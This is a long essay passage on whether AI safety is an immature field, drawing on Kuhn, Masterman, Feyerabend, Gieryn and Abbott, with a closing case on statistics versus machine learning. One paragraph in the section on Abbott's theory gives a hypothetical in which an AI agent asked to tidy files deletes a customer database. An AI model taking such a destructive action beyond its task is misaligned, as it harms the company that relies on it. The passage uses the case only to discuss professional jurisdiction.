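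"Rigid definition" also has to mean the same thing in both premises. In Kuhn's passage, it concerns whom the members of a profession count as colleagues. If Franklin's followers agreed to ignore Nollet, their field would have had a rigid definition in this sense even if Nollet went on calling himself an electrician. Much of the dispute over AI safety is between fields. A safety engineer's objection to how alignment researchers use the word "safe" does not show that those researchers disagree with one another. The best evidence for the second premise is disagreement inside the field, such as over whether AI safety covers all harms or mainly catastrophes.

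This argument is easy to confuse with an invalid one, which concludes that AI safety has no paradigm because its researchers have deep debates about legitimate methods, problems and standards of solution. Kuhn says in his fifth chapter that members of a field often have such debates before it has a paradigm. But inferring the lack of a paradigm from the debates affirms the consequent, because the debates might have another cause.

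Kuhn says such debates also return just before and during scientific revolutions, because scientists start to doubt a paradigm they already have. Physicists argued about the standards of their science when quantum mechanics replaced Newton's mechanics, and some of those arguments were still going on when Kuhn wrote. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism had set off similar arguments in the nineteenth century.

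Kuhn's account supports part of the argument. He says that debates about standards are almost non-existent during normal science. If he is right, a field that often has deep debates about standards is probably not doing normal science, either because it has no suitable paradigm yet or because it is in a crisis. There is no obvious paradigm that AI safety researchers once shared and now doubt, so a crisis seems less likely. This argument is better than the one from borders, but it applies only to disputes over standards, not to disputes over scope or authority.

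### Fields that Kuhn set apart

Kuhn did not expect every field to follow the pattern of electricity. In *The Route to Normal Science*, he says that specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum have usually come with a field's first paradigm. But he makes an exception for fields like medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet "an external social need". (He also says that journals and societies had recently acquired a prestige of their own, which suggests that founding one no longer says much about whether a field has a paradigm.)

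The exception covers only this link between institutions and paradigms, and does not mention rigid definitions. But a passage in Kuhn's final chapter seems to extend it. He says that scientists can concentrate on problems they have good reason to think they can solve, while engineers and many doctors have to take on urgent problems whether or not they have the tools. A field that has to take on urgent problems cannot easily turn outsiders away. If a hospital's patients keep catching infections, it may need a microbiologist, a nurse and a plumber. They may well disagree about whose problem it is, but this would not show that microbiology is immature.

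AI safety fits this description well, at least on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which counts a project as part of the field because of the harm it aims to prevent. The field's borders would then be open partly because people with many kinds of training can help prevent harm. But Kuhn also expected researchers who choose problems for their social importance to solve them more slowly than those who choose problems they have the tools to solve, and an AI safety researcher who appeals to the exception should probably accept that too.

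Kuhn also exempts fields such as biochemistry that arose "by division and recombination of specialties already matured". These fields did not have to go through a long period of rival schools, presumably because their founders could start with methods that already worked.

Kuhn returned to the subject late in life. Politi, in *Scientific Revolutions, Specialization and the Discovery of the Structure of DNA*, quotes him on specialties that form where two older ones seem to overlap, such as physical chemistry and molecular biology. Neither parent absorbs the new field, though people often welcome it as a reunion of the two. It gradually acquires its own journals, professional society and often its own departments. Politi argues that this amounts to a revolution for the scientists who move into the new field, even though the parent fields continue. While the new field is forming, a biology department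 and a chemistry department could easily dispute which of them should hire a molecular biologist, although both have paradigms to work from.

Kuhn's exemption for fields formed from mature ones probably covers some technical branches of AI safety but not the whole field. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning models can borrow working methods from both machine learning and computer security. But alignment seems to have different origins. The discussions of superintelligent machines in the mid-2000s, from which AI safety took its name, did not bring together two established sciences.

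### Subjects and communities

Kuhn makes the most important qualification in the postscript, where he admits that he had written as though every subject of research had its own scientific community. Historians had pointed out to him that this is often false. There was no physics community, for example, until the middle of the nineteenth century, when parts of two older communities, mathematics and natural philosophy, merged. He now says that a paradigm governs "not a subject matter but rather a group of practitioners".

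Kuhn's main example is the theory of matter. Critics had objected that scientists disagreed for centuries about what matter is made of, so mature sciences could not have the consensus he described. Kuhn accepted the history but denied that it was a counterexample. Until about 1920, he says, the theory of matter was not the special subject of any scientific community. Many groups of specialists used theories of matter as tools, sometimes choosing different ones and criticising one another's choices. In a reply to his critics, which Lakatos and Musgrave published in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he adds that each group could still have been doing normal science.

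Even members of one community do not have to agree about everything. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century all used rules that John Dalton's atomic theory had made standard, such as the rule that elements combine in constant proportions by weight. But they disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Kuhn says that how much a community has to agree on depends on what it does.

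AI safety may be a subject that several communities study. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether AI safety as a whole has a paradigm, and it is better to ask whether each community has one. Kuhn thought that a typical community might have a hundred members or fewer, and that a historian could find it by looking at who attends the same conferences, who exchanges drafts and who cites whom. The people who study the internal computations of models, the people who test models for dangerous abilities and the people who write safety cases could turn out to be separate communities, and some of these might have exemplars while others do not.

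This distinction could be used to excuse any quarrelsome field, since one could always divide it into groups small enough to agree. Kuhn guards against this by insisting that historians identify a community first and only then look for what its members share. The comparison with the theory of matter is also incomplete, because the chemists and physicists who disagreed about matter had paradigms for much of their other work. Alignment researchers seem to be a community formed around the disputed subject, with their own forums and training programmes. If they lack a shared exemplar for alignment, it does not help them much that other communities also work on AI safety. The distinction is therefore a better defence of AI safety in the wide sense than of alignment.

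### Is an atom of helium a molecule?

Members of two mature sciences can disagree even about a basic term they share. In his fifth chapter, Kuhn describes how James Senior asked a leading chemist and a leading physicist whether a single helium atom is a molecule. Both answered without hesitation. The chemist said that it was, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the behaviour of a gas by the motion of its particles. The physicist said that it was not, because it has no molecular spectrum, the pattern of light characteristic of molecules. They disagreed because they had learned what a molecule is by solving different problems.

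On Kuhn's account, the two scientists disagreed because each had learned from the exemplars of a mature field, so their disagreement doesn't suggest that chemistry or physics lacks a paradigm. Some quarrels over the word "safe" may have a similar origin. A safety engineer and an alignment researcher could both be using the word competently and still disagree, because the engineer may have learned it from accidents in which a machine worked as designed and still injured someone, and the researcher from cases in which a program pursued the wrong goal.

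However, the chemist and the physicist would presumably have predicted the same result for any experiment on helium, so they didn't need to agree on what "molecule" meant. An engineer and an alignment researcher who disagree about whether a model is safe may also disagree about what it will do and whether a company should release it. The story is also a single anecdote that Kuhn heard from Senior.

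In the final chapter, Kuhn describes social scientists arguing passionately about whether fields such as psychology are sciences, and he doubts that a definition could settle much. He suspects that they really want to know why their fields do not move ahead as physics does. Judging by the history of the natural sciences, he thinks these concerns will end only when the members of a field agree about their "past and present accomplishments". He notices that economists argue less than other social scientists about whether their field is a science, and wonders whether this is because they know what science is or because they agree about economics.

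Kuhn's account partly supports the claim. He treats arguments about a field's status as a symptom of immaturity, since he says that today's sciences had similar arguments before they had paradigms. But he is describing doubt among a field's own members about whether they are making progress, and a dispute over whether prompt injection belongs to security or to alignment need not involve that doubt. And if he is right about how such doubts end, a committee that agreed on a definition of AI safety would not make the field more mature by doing so.

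### No paradigm, or several?

A field may lack a single paradigm because it has none or because it has too many. Margaret Masterman complained in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, an essay in the same 1970 volume, that Kuhn had not properly distinguished these conditions.

In what she calls non-paradigm science, researchers do not yet have a technique that solves problems. All facts seem equally relevant, every writer starts again from the beginning, and the work is hard to tell apart from philosophy. In multiple-paradigm science, several groups each have a technique that works. Within the area that a technique defines, researchers can solve puzzles and make progress, sometimes with quite advanced technology. But each area is narrower than the subject they set out to understand, and the techniques imply conflicting definitions of it. Researchers therefore go on debating the foundations, and the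 field as a whole makes no long-run progress. Masterman thought this was the state of psychology, social science and information science in her day. She expected it to end when someone found a deeper, though cruder, paradigm that could absorb or defeat the others. (She also has a third term, dual-paradigm science, for the contest between two paradigms just before a revolution.)

Kuhn takes a similar view in the postscript, where he says that all scientific communities, including the rival schools of a field's early years, have a paradigm of some sort, and that the kind of paradigm changes when a field matures. A mature field's paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed. By this later account, "pre-paradigmatic" is misleading. Alignment researchers who use it of their own field usually mean that they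 lack agreed foundations, which could be true whether the field has no paradigm or several.

Suppose one group of researchers trains models on people's judgements, another traces a model's behaviour to its internal computations, and a third looks for inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions. Each group might make steady progress by its own standards without being able to say whether a given model is safe. They would probably disagree about the borders of AI safety, because each technique suggests a different idea of what the field is about. We should therefore expect contested borders both in a field with several paradigms and in a field with none, so they cannot show which kind of field AI safety is. The distinction matters because Masterman regards multiple-paradigm science as full science, provided that one judges each area as a separate field.

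She also warned that a technique can attract many researchers without being any good, because scientists sometimes follow a fashion and copy one another before anyone has properly examined whether the technique suits the problem. She saw this throughout the newer sciences, especially where people used computers to give a false impression of efficiency, and she hoped such work would eventually collapse. In AI safety, an example might be a benchmark on which hundreds of teams compete although nobody has shown that a better score means a less dangerous model. From the outside, their work could look much like normal science.

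### Is consensus a good sign?

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that consensus is a poor measure of a science. In his contribution to Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, he reports that several social scientists told him they now knew how to turn their field into a science. They would restrict criticism, reduce the number of general theories to one, and make students and restless colleagues conform.

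Feyerabend also argued that Kuhn's description of normal science applies equally well to organised crime. A professional safebreaker spends little time on foundations and makes special tools for a particular safe, and his colleagues blame him if he fails to open it. The bank robber John Dillinger built life-size models of banks to rehearse in. Feyerabend thought Kuhn could not distinguish science from crime because he had never discussed the aim of science.

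This objection is serious for anyone who takes settled borders as a sign of maturity. A group can produce agreement by choosing its members. If alignment researchers admitted only people who shared their assumptions, and ignored ethicists and engineers, they would have clear borders and much consensus without knowing any more about how to make AI safe.

Kuhn's reply in the same volume is that the social scientists had badly misread him. He had no recipe for turning an immature field into a mature one and did not believe that there was one. He also says what, besides agreement, a mature field needs. Among fields that try to explain natural phenomena in detail, a field first becomes mature when it has theory and technique that meet four conditions:

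1. The field yields concrete predictions about some range of phenomena.
2. For some interesting part of that range, the predictions consistently succeed.
3. The methods of prediction have roots in a theory that justifies them, explains why their success is limited and suggests how to improve them.
4. Improving them is difficult and sometimes demands the greatest talent.

Kuhn illustrates the second condition by comparing astronomy with astrology. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the earth at the centre of the universe, always predicted the positions of the planets to within a recognised margin of error. Astrologers could not say in advance which of their predictions would succeed, except for those about the tides and the average menstrual cycle. They would have failed this test even if they had agreed with one another completely. Kuhn did not mind if the rest of his description fitted the bank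 robbers, since he was discussing only fields that try to explain nature.

This answers the charge that any closed and obedient group would count as a mature science. But Kuhn also makes each scientific community the only judge of its own work, so its members might still be generous about what counts as success. Even so, an outsider can often check a concrete prediction, but has no similar way to check whether a consensus is sincere.

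None of the four conditions concerns jurisdiction, so a field could meet or fail all of them whether or not other fields claimed its subject. Even a reader who accepts Kuhn's account of maturity would do better to ask what AI safety researchers can predict than who else claims their subject.

AI safety researchers may find reliable prediction difficult because the models they study keep changing, which has little to do with the age of their field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn later argued that some social sciences could not sustain long periods of normal science, partly because social and political systems keep changing and so call for new interpretations. The things that natural scientists study stay the same in the relevant respects. AI models are more like social systems, since developers replace them every few months. If what researchers learn about one model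 does not carry over to the next, they may have to keep starting again, wherever they draw the borders of the field.

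## Why do established fields and professions fight over territory?

The sociologists Thomas Gieryn and Andrew Abbott offer reasons to expect territorial disputes whatever a field's maturity. Gieryn points out that a field's borders help determine who gets public trust and public money. Abbott argues that professions depend on problems that other professions could also claim, so they can rarely stop competing. How much we can infer about a field from such a dispute depends on how often fields with a paradigm have them too, and Kuhn gives no figure for that.

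### Tyndall's two accounts of science

Philosophers have long looked for a feature that all sciences have and nothing else does. Gieryn was more interested in how scientists distinguish science from other activities in practice, when they want something from the public or politicians. They contrast selected characteristics of science with another activity in a way that makes scientists look like the right people to believe or fund.

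His longest example is John Tyndall (1820–1893), a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and whose rivals were the clergy and engineers. The clergy still had great authority over how people understood nature. The church held national days of prayer against cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866, and clergymen credited the nation's prayers when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid. Tyndall supported a proposal to have the country pray for the patients of one hospital and compare death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. Engineers were an obstacle because many Britons believed that self-taught craftsmen had built the country's steam engines and telegraphs without help from science, and so saw little reason to pay for research.

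Tyndall described science to the clergy as useful, because it improved people's material lives, and as empirical, because scientists check their theories against facts. When he was distinguishing science from engineering, he described it as theoretical, because scientists look behind the facts for causes that nobody can see. He also said that science no more needed a practical use than Homer's *Iliad* did. In an 1876 lecture on beer, he argued that brewers had learned from long experience which conditions led to success but not why, so they could not explain why a batch went sour.

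These descriptions conflict, but Gieryn does not think Tyndall was dishonest. Science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasised whichever side helped his case. If he had defended science only for its usefulness, ministers could have replied that the industrialists who profited from it should pay for it.

Tyndall's disputes don't seem to have come from confusion about physics. By Kuhn's standards, physicists had had a paradigm in mechanics since Newton, but they lacked money and a secure place in schools and universities. They gained both within a few decades of Tyndall's death, and by 1914 the British government was spending £2 million a year on civil research. Gieryn thinks Tyndall's style of argument contributed to this, though he cannot show how much. It didn't always work. Tyndall spent sixteen years advising the Board of Trade on lighting Britain's lighthouses, but he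 lost the argument to the engineers and resigned in protest.

### Excluding rivals and avoiding blame

Tyndall wanted to extend scientists' authority into areas others controlled. Gieryn says members of a field also do boundary-work when they want to keep its authority and resources for themselves or to protect their work from outside control.

His example of excluding rivals is the quarrel over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, each responsible for one mental faculty, and that bumps on the skull show how large these organs are. Their leading Scottish advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820.

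The anatomists at the city's medical school thought phrenology was nonsense. Combe had claimed that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton measured and found the opposite. Combe replied that the measurements were irrelevant because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton then challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe said that the experts had already made up their minds, and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

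Edinburgh University refused to make Combe its professor of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenology section. Scientists later took some phrenological ideas into the study of the brain without accepting Combe as a colleague.

This dispute was about both authority and standards. Both sides said they were the real scientists. An observer could not have told from the quarrel alone which side had the better theory, and Hamilton's measurements were much more informative.

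Gieryn's example of scientists protecting their autonomy is a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from American research. That August, the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at one optics conference. The academy's panel replied that universities produce basic knowledge, not instructions for making weapons. It concluded that very little of the technology leaking to the Soviets came from scientific communication, and that the government should leave university research unrestricted. But the panel also argued that America's technological lead depended on that research, and hinted that universities needed more money.

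The panel therefore drew a clear line between basic and applied science when it wanted freedom and blurred the line when it wanted funding. Gieryn says the two positions are compatible, because basic knowledge can later have military uses. Scientists can also use the line to hold whoever applied the knowledge responsible for the harm. An AI laboratory could do the same by publishing a risky technique as basic research and holding its users responsible for the results.

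Gieryn's study shows that members of established sciences do boundary-work, but not how often, because he chose his three cases to illustrate an idea. All three concern the border between science and something else, such as religion, engineering, government or a discredited theory. Most disputes over AI safety are between disciplines. Gieryn expects the same style of argument in such disputes, but he does not examine an example.

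### How a profession claims a problem

Abbott's theory is a closer match because it is about competition between groups that all have some expertise. In *The system of professions* (1988), he argues that we can understand a profession's history only by studying how it gains and loses jurisdiction, its recognised claim to a kind of work. The textbook chapter *Boundary work and social closure* emphasises his claim that professions compete constantly.

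Part of a task is objective, such as the fact that a leg is broken. But a profession also describes the problem in its own terms, and a rival can describe it differently. Abbott divides professional work into three acts. Diagnosis is fitting the facts of a case into the profession's categories, treatment is prescribing what to do, and inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection is not obvious.

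Suppose a company asks an AI agent to tidy its files, and the agent deletes a customer database. An alignment researcher might say that the model followed its instructions at the expense of what the company wanted, and recommend more training. A security specialist might say that the agent had permissions it didn't need, and remove them. A safety engineer might find that nobody had listed deletion as a hazard, and ask for a proper analysis before anyone uses the agent again. All three could be right, and all three remedies could help, so further facts about the incident might not settle whose problem it is.

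The kind of reasoning a profession uses affects how well it can keep its territory. If the reasoning is too obscure, outsiders have no grounds to trust it. If it becomes routine, other people can learn to do it, or a machine can. A field may then lose territory because its methods work. If alignment researchers developed a reliable test for deceptive models, for instance, ordinary auditors might soon be running it, and this scientific progress might lead the two groups to argue over who was competent to interpret the results.

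Abbott thinks abstract knowledge is a profession's best protection because it lets members redefine old problems and claim new ones. Academics therefore play an important role by connecting a profession's everyday work to widely respected values such as logic and science, even if practitioners rely a good deal on habit and guesswork.

### Workplaces, public opinion and the law

Professions claim territory in three arenas. In the workplace, people tend to do whatever needs doing, and the official divisions between professions become less clear. The public, however, imagines distinct professions with clearly separate tasks. The law is the most formal arena, and can give one profession a monopoly over a task or over payment for it. Legal claims are usually the hardest to overturn.

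American doctors won much of their territory through law. According to the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*, elite physicians in West Virginia obtained a law requiring doctors to hold a licence, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1889. Physicians in other states then campaigned for similar laws, which led to decades of confrontations. The laws eventually turned an unregulated occupation into a profession with government backing.

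More than a century later, doctors still have to defend this territory. In a Utah pilot programme, a chatbot from the company Doctronic assesses patients and recommends whether to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 drugs. The state planned to phase out doctors' review of each case. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board called for the programme's immediate suspension, according to STAT News' *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety, Ethics, and Human Care* (2026). The board said it had learned of the pilot only after the launch, and that continuing without proper clinical oversight could put people at risk. The board may well be right about the risk, and it is also defending doctors' control over prescribing.

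A claim does not have to end in complete victory. Abbott describes several kinds of settlement:

- One profession may control the work completely, which he calls full jurisdiction.
- One group may work under another's direction, as nurses have traditionally worked under doctors.
- Professions of similar standing may divide the work, as architects and engineers do on a large building.
- A profession may control the theory while others also practise, as psychiatrists once did with psychotherapy.
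- A profession may have the right to advise on work that it does not control.
- Professions may do similar work for different clients, with one serving richer people and another serving poorer ones.

In most of these settlements, more than one group still deals with the same problem. Psychiatrists and other therapists treat similar patients, and everyone involved knows roughly what they are allowed to do, but an outsider might conclude that nobody has settled whose work it is.

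The contest over AI safety is at different stages in the three arenas. In companies, people with many kinds of training already work on the same models. In law, much is still undecided. A government would settle an important claim if it required outside audits of AI companies and specified who could carry them out.

### Why settled borders come open again

Abbott calls the professions a system because a change in one tends to disturb the others. Only one profession can have full jurisdiction over a problem. A profession that loses work may look for more, and when one gives up a task, others may try to take it over.

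Territorial disputes often start for reasons that have nothing to do with what anybody knows. English lawyers used to earn fees by checking who owned a piece of land before it changed hands. A public register would have made that checking easier, and in 1897 one lawyer, W. Golden, called any approach to land registration "a public calamity". Professions also expand when they have more members than work. Doctors, for example, periodically take back parts of primary care that they had left to other groups.

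New technology opens territory that nobody owns yet. One of Abbott's case studies follows librarians, computer programmers and operations researchers as they competed over who would handle information. AI models have probably opened more territory than earlier computers did, and much faster. On Abbott's theory, we should expect security specialists, engineers, ethicists and machine learning researchers to move in and argue over it, even if all of them come from fields with a paradigm.

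This explanation of the disputes over AI safety is plausible but hard to test. If professions are always competing, finding a dispute confirms little, and someone who believes the theory can explain the absence of one as a temporary settlement. In a 1989 review of Abbott's book, the sociologist Paul DiMaggio also thought that the scheme of diagnosis, inference and treatment was only partly successful. Abbott's cases still make it hard to maintain that established professions rarely fight over territory, but they don't show whether such disputes are less common among them than in immature fields.

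### Keeping a problem without solving it

Abbott's scheme suggests that a profession that claims a problem offers both to diagnose and to treat it. *Jurisdictional Gerrymandering* (Zilberstein, 2026) describes developers of health care AI models who separate the two. They present their work as relevant to health equity, meaning fairness in people's health and the care they receive, but accept that technology cannot solve health inequity.

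AI practitioners adjust the limits of their expertise for different parts of the health equity problem, rather than claiming to have a solution or leaving the matter to others. Zilberstein calls this critiquing, projecting and dissolving jurisdiction. A team might, for example, cite unequal care as a reason to build its model, then say that hospitals and governments have to deal with the causes. Sharing the moral goal lets practitioners keep a role in discussions of health equity without becoming accountable for achieving it. They can also keep using the goal to justify new projects, whether or not earlier ones helped.

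The same could happen in AI safety. A company might say that making AI safe is a task for all of society, and still expect to be among the first that governments consult about it. This need not be cynical, since no company could manage every social effect of its models. But it means some borders may stay vague because vagueness suits the people who work there, and a scientific discovery would not necessarily clarify them. Zilberstein studied one area of AI development, so it is not yet clear whether safety researchers behave the same way.

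### Knowledge that travels

In a later book, *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001), Abbott predicts that "problem-driven" knowledge, which people organise around one problem, will lose out to "problem-portable" knowledge, which they can apply to many. If he is right, fields like AI safety are at a disadvantage. An interdisciplinary field such as population studies may flourish for a while, but economists and other disciplinary researchers can apply their methods to its problem and to many others. Universities also organise their degrees, and much of their hiring, by discipline.

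Under the wide definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, AI safety is problem-driven, because projects belong to it by virtue of the harm they aim to reduce. If Abbott is right, general disciplines such as machine learning and computer security should gradually take over whatever proves useful in AI safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits this prediction quite well, since it spread from AI safety to the whole industry. One could equally say that safety researchers had produced portable knowledge of their own. Either way, the loss of territory would be a poor sign of immaturity, because others adopted the method when they found that it worked.

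There are also reasons to doubt the prediction. Abbott's explanation relies on universities, but much AI safety research takes place in companies, government institutes and charities, which can hire people to work on a problem for as long as someone pays. Medicine is also organised around a problem, and it has lasted with the help of licensing laws. The sociologist John Holmwood has pointed out that Abbott's own discipline, sociology, looks much like the interdisciplinary fields that Abbott considers weak. Sociologists study almost anything and keep rediscovering old concepts under new names.

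Sociology may show what happens to a discipline with no jurisdiction outside the university. Many of the first American social scientists had trained in Germany, where social science grew out of the study of law, but in the United States they set up separate departments. In the early twentieth century, American lawyers worked to regain control over questions of legal and social reform. Sociologists were busy establishing themselves as a rigorous academic science and arguing with one another, and they were among the last to take the government jobs that the New Deal created in the 1930s. Economists, by contrast, found lasting work as advisers to governments and businesses. Economics is now the more coherent discipline, possibly because this outside work encouraged economists to agree on theory and method, while sociologists were free to diverge.

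If this explanation is correct, jurisdiction affects whether a field agrees on its foundations, rather than the reverse. Steady demand for safety assessments might then push AI safety researchers towards common methods. However, the explanation relies heavily on one history, and AI safety differs from sociology in having too many groups claiming jurisdiction rather than too few clients. Economists also achieved some of their coherence by marginalizing dissenters. Feyerabend warned about this sort of agreement, and it does not show that economists' theories are more accurate.

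### Winning territory and knowing something

Neither Gieryn nor Abbott set out to explain why some theories are true. Combe and the anatomists both did boundary-work, and an astrologer could too, so doing it doesn't show that a field's claims are true. Holding jurisdiction doesn't show this either. When the Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's licensing law, surgeons had anaesthetics and antiseptics, but doctors had no effective drug for most infections. Patients could tell from a licence who had the legal right to treat them, but it was a weaker guide to whether the treatment would work.

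Knowledge has some influence on these contests. A profession that cannot persuade academics and the public that it knows something will struggle to win a monopoly, and one whose treatments visibly fail may lose the monopoly it has. But persuading people is only loosely related to being right, especially when clients cannot easily judge the results, as when governments consult AI safety researchers about catastrophes that have never happened. Those governments might give the field secure jurisdiction before its methods are good enough to justify it, or still refuse it once they are.

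### Boundaries before fields

Abbott's own essay *Things of Boundaries* (1995) gives the immaturity reading some support. He argues that it is a mistake to look for the borders between social groups as though the groups already existed. He says we should start with boundaries and ask how people link them into units, in a passage that Kannegieter's *Boundary weaving* (2010) uses as an epigraph. Bucher's *Boundaries Inequalities and Legitimacies* quotes a shorter version: "Boundaries come first, then entities."

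Work on AI safety contains many local differences, such as whether researchers study present harms or future catastrophes, publish at conferences or on forums, and deal with accidents or attackers. On Abbott's view, AI safety becomes a distinct thing when people join enough of these differences into a single boundary. If they are still arguing about which differences matter, the field may be only partly formed. In the Utah dispute, by contrast, nobody doubts that medicine exists as a profession.

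*Ecologies of Boundaries*, another sociological study of partly formed territories, compares three emerging "proto-jurisdictions" in Denmark, one of them concerned with water, and examines the boundary-work that professionals do there. The people who compete for these new territories may have trained in old and successful professions.

Abbott's essay therefore supports the view that AI safety is young as a social unit, which is closest to the institutional sense of "immature". The support is only partial, because alignment researchers already have their own training programmes and forums with admission rules. The essay gives much less reason to think that the researchers lack a paradigm, because a paradigm can come before a community. Newton's mechanics had guided research for well over a century before there was a physics community in Kuhn's sense.

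## Does statistics versus machine learning refute the claim?

Statistics and machine learning are the usual counterexample to the claim that a field with unsettled borders has no paradigm. People in both fields learn from data and have argued for decades about whose work that is, yet few outsiders would call either field immature. The case is also a closer parallel to AI safety than Tyndall's quarrels with the clergy, since both sides are technical disciplines with a claim to the same problems. But it refutes the strict version of the claim only if at least one of the two fields had a paradigm while its borders were in dispute, which is harder to show than people tend to assume.

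### Statisticians against their own border

The dispute started inside statistics, more than twenty years before a machine learning community existed to compete with it. In *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962), Tukey, who worked at Princeton and Bell Labs, wrote that he had long thought he was a statistician but had begun to doubt it. Mathematical statisticians were proving theorems, but he cared more about how people use data, from planning its collection to interpreting the results. He called this wider subject data analysis, and included statistical theory only where it helped someone analyse data.

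Tukey argued that data analysis was a science because it had intellectual content, an understandable organisation, and experience as its final test. Mathematics did not meet the third criterion, since mathematicians settle questions by proof. He left statisticians to choose between experience and proof as their standard. He also described data analysis as a science defined by a problem that turns up everywhere rather than by a particular subject, so he evidently did not think a science needed a subject area of its own.

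Tukey once suggested at a meeting that statisticians should look at how people actually analysed data. An eminent colleague replied that young statisticians should be careful not to do too much of this, because it might distort their ideas.

Other statisticians repeated his appeal over the next forty years. Chambers (1993), in *Greater or lesser statistics*, defined greater statistics as everything related to learning from data, from the first planning to the final report, and lesser statistics as what the profession's textbooks, journals and dissertations contained. In 2001 William Cleveland, also from Bell Labs, proposed that university departments give 20 percent of their effort to theory, 15 percent to computing with data and 15 percent to teaching. Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), recalls that everything done in several departments he knew well would have fit into Cleveland's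 20 percent for theory. Peng (2017), in *Thoughts on David Donoho's “Fifty Years of Data Science”*, thinks the efforts to widen the field have to some extent failed, since the textbooks in a typical PhD programme have changed so little.

### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman brought machine learning into the argument. He had left an academic post in probability and worked for thirteen years as a consultant, predicting things like ozone levels and the class of a ship from its radar returns. When he told a prominent statistician about a prediction method he was using, the statistician first asked what his model for the data was.

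Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictures nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, into an outcome, such as survival. Researchers in what he calls the data modelling culture assume a formula for what happens inside the box, including a random part. They estimate the formula's unknown numbers from the data, then check whether it fits. Researchers in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside of the box as unknown. They look for any procedure that predicts the outcome well, and test it on cases they did not use to build it. Breiman guessed that 98 percent of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and that most members of the second worked in other fields.

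He had two main complaints about data models. First, a researcher who fits a formula learns about the formula, and learns about nature only if the formula is roughly right. The usual checks were too weak to establish this. In a simulation with seven predictors, standard tests did not reject a straight-line relationship until the true relationship was extremely curved. Second, many formulas fit about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and the best choice usually has many rivals with errors within 1 percent of its own, each of which gives a different account of which predictors matter.

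Meanwhile, algorithmic methods were predicting much better. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and Breiman's random forests take the majority vote of many such trees. On a letter-recognition test, a single tree misclassified 12.4 percent of the letters and a forest 3.4 percent.

The journal printed replies from several statisticians. David Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in their data. For example, officials might want to know how many cancers Americans would avoid if doctors used 10 percent fewer X-rays, and they could not learn this from a good record of predicting cancer under current practice. Breiman agreed about such cases but complained that Cox wanted a data model almost everywhere else too. Bradley Efron warned that new methods tend to look better than old ones, partly because their inventors put more effort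 into tuning them, and that complicated methods are harder to criticise.

*Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2020), a blog on causal inference, treats both replies as a defence of the search for causes. That fits Efron, who wrote that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. It fits Cox less well, because he was describing the style of work he preferred and conceded that a black box is sometimes better, as in flood forecasting. In *The Two Cultures*, a reassessment after twenty years, the statistician Robert Kass still thinks that Breiman was wrong to put prediction before explanation. Efron, however, moved some way towards Breiman's view, writing in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (2020) that Breiman "turned out to be more prescient than me" about how important prediction algorithms would become.

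### Two models that predict almost equally well

A small example shows how both cultures can be right. Suppose that farmers nearly always apply two fertilisers together. Let x1 and x2 be the amounts of each, measured from their averages, and let the yield be

y = x1 + x2 + noise

The noise has variance 1 and is unrelated to the fertilisers. Each fertiliser also has variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.99. One more unit of either fertiliser raises the yield by one unit.

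Now suppose that someone predicts the yield with 2·x1 and ignores the second fertiliser. The error is

(x1 + x2 + noise) − 2·x1 = (x2 − x1) + noise

The variance of x2 − x1 is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, so the expected squared error is 1.02, compared with 1.00 for the true formula. The shortcut raises the error by only 2 percent, although it doubles the effect of the first fertiliser and gives the second no effect. A model that used 2·x2 would predict just as well and make the opposite mistake. Breiman points out in his rejoinder that deleting one of two highly correlated predictors will not affect accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot show that the deleted one was unimportant.

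Each camp can verify the other's result. A statistician can try both formulas on new fields and confirm that the shortcut is only slightly worse. With enough data, a machine learning researcher can estimate both effects at once and find that each is close to 1. With 100 fields, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.7, so an effect of 1 would be hard to distinguish from no effect. With 10,000 fields, the standard error is about 0.07. An experiment would be simpler. If a farmer adds one unit of the second fertiliser alone, the yield rises by one unit on average, whereas the shortcut predicts no change.

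They could also agree about when the shortcut would fail. If farmers stopped applying the fertilisers together and the correlation fell to zero, the shortcut's expected squared error would rise to 3.00, while the true formula's would stay at 1.00. Cox was worried about this situation. The shortcut may work well enough for a trader forecasting the next harvest, but it would mislead a farmer deciding which fertiliser to give up.

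Efron shows the same gap between prediction and estimation with 25 measurements that follow a bell curve. Using their median instead of their mean to estimate the true average makes the expected squared error 57 percent larger. Using the median to predict the next measurement makes the error only 2 percent larger, because most of that error comes from the random variation of the new measurement.

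His larger example uses the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer. He trained a random forest on half of the men, and it made one mistake in classifying the other 51. When he removed the gene that contributed most and retrained the forest, it made none. It also made none after he removed all 348 genes that the first forest used. Evidently a great many genes are weakly related to the disease, so a forest could predict cancer from many different sets of them, and its success did not show which genes mattered.

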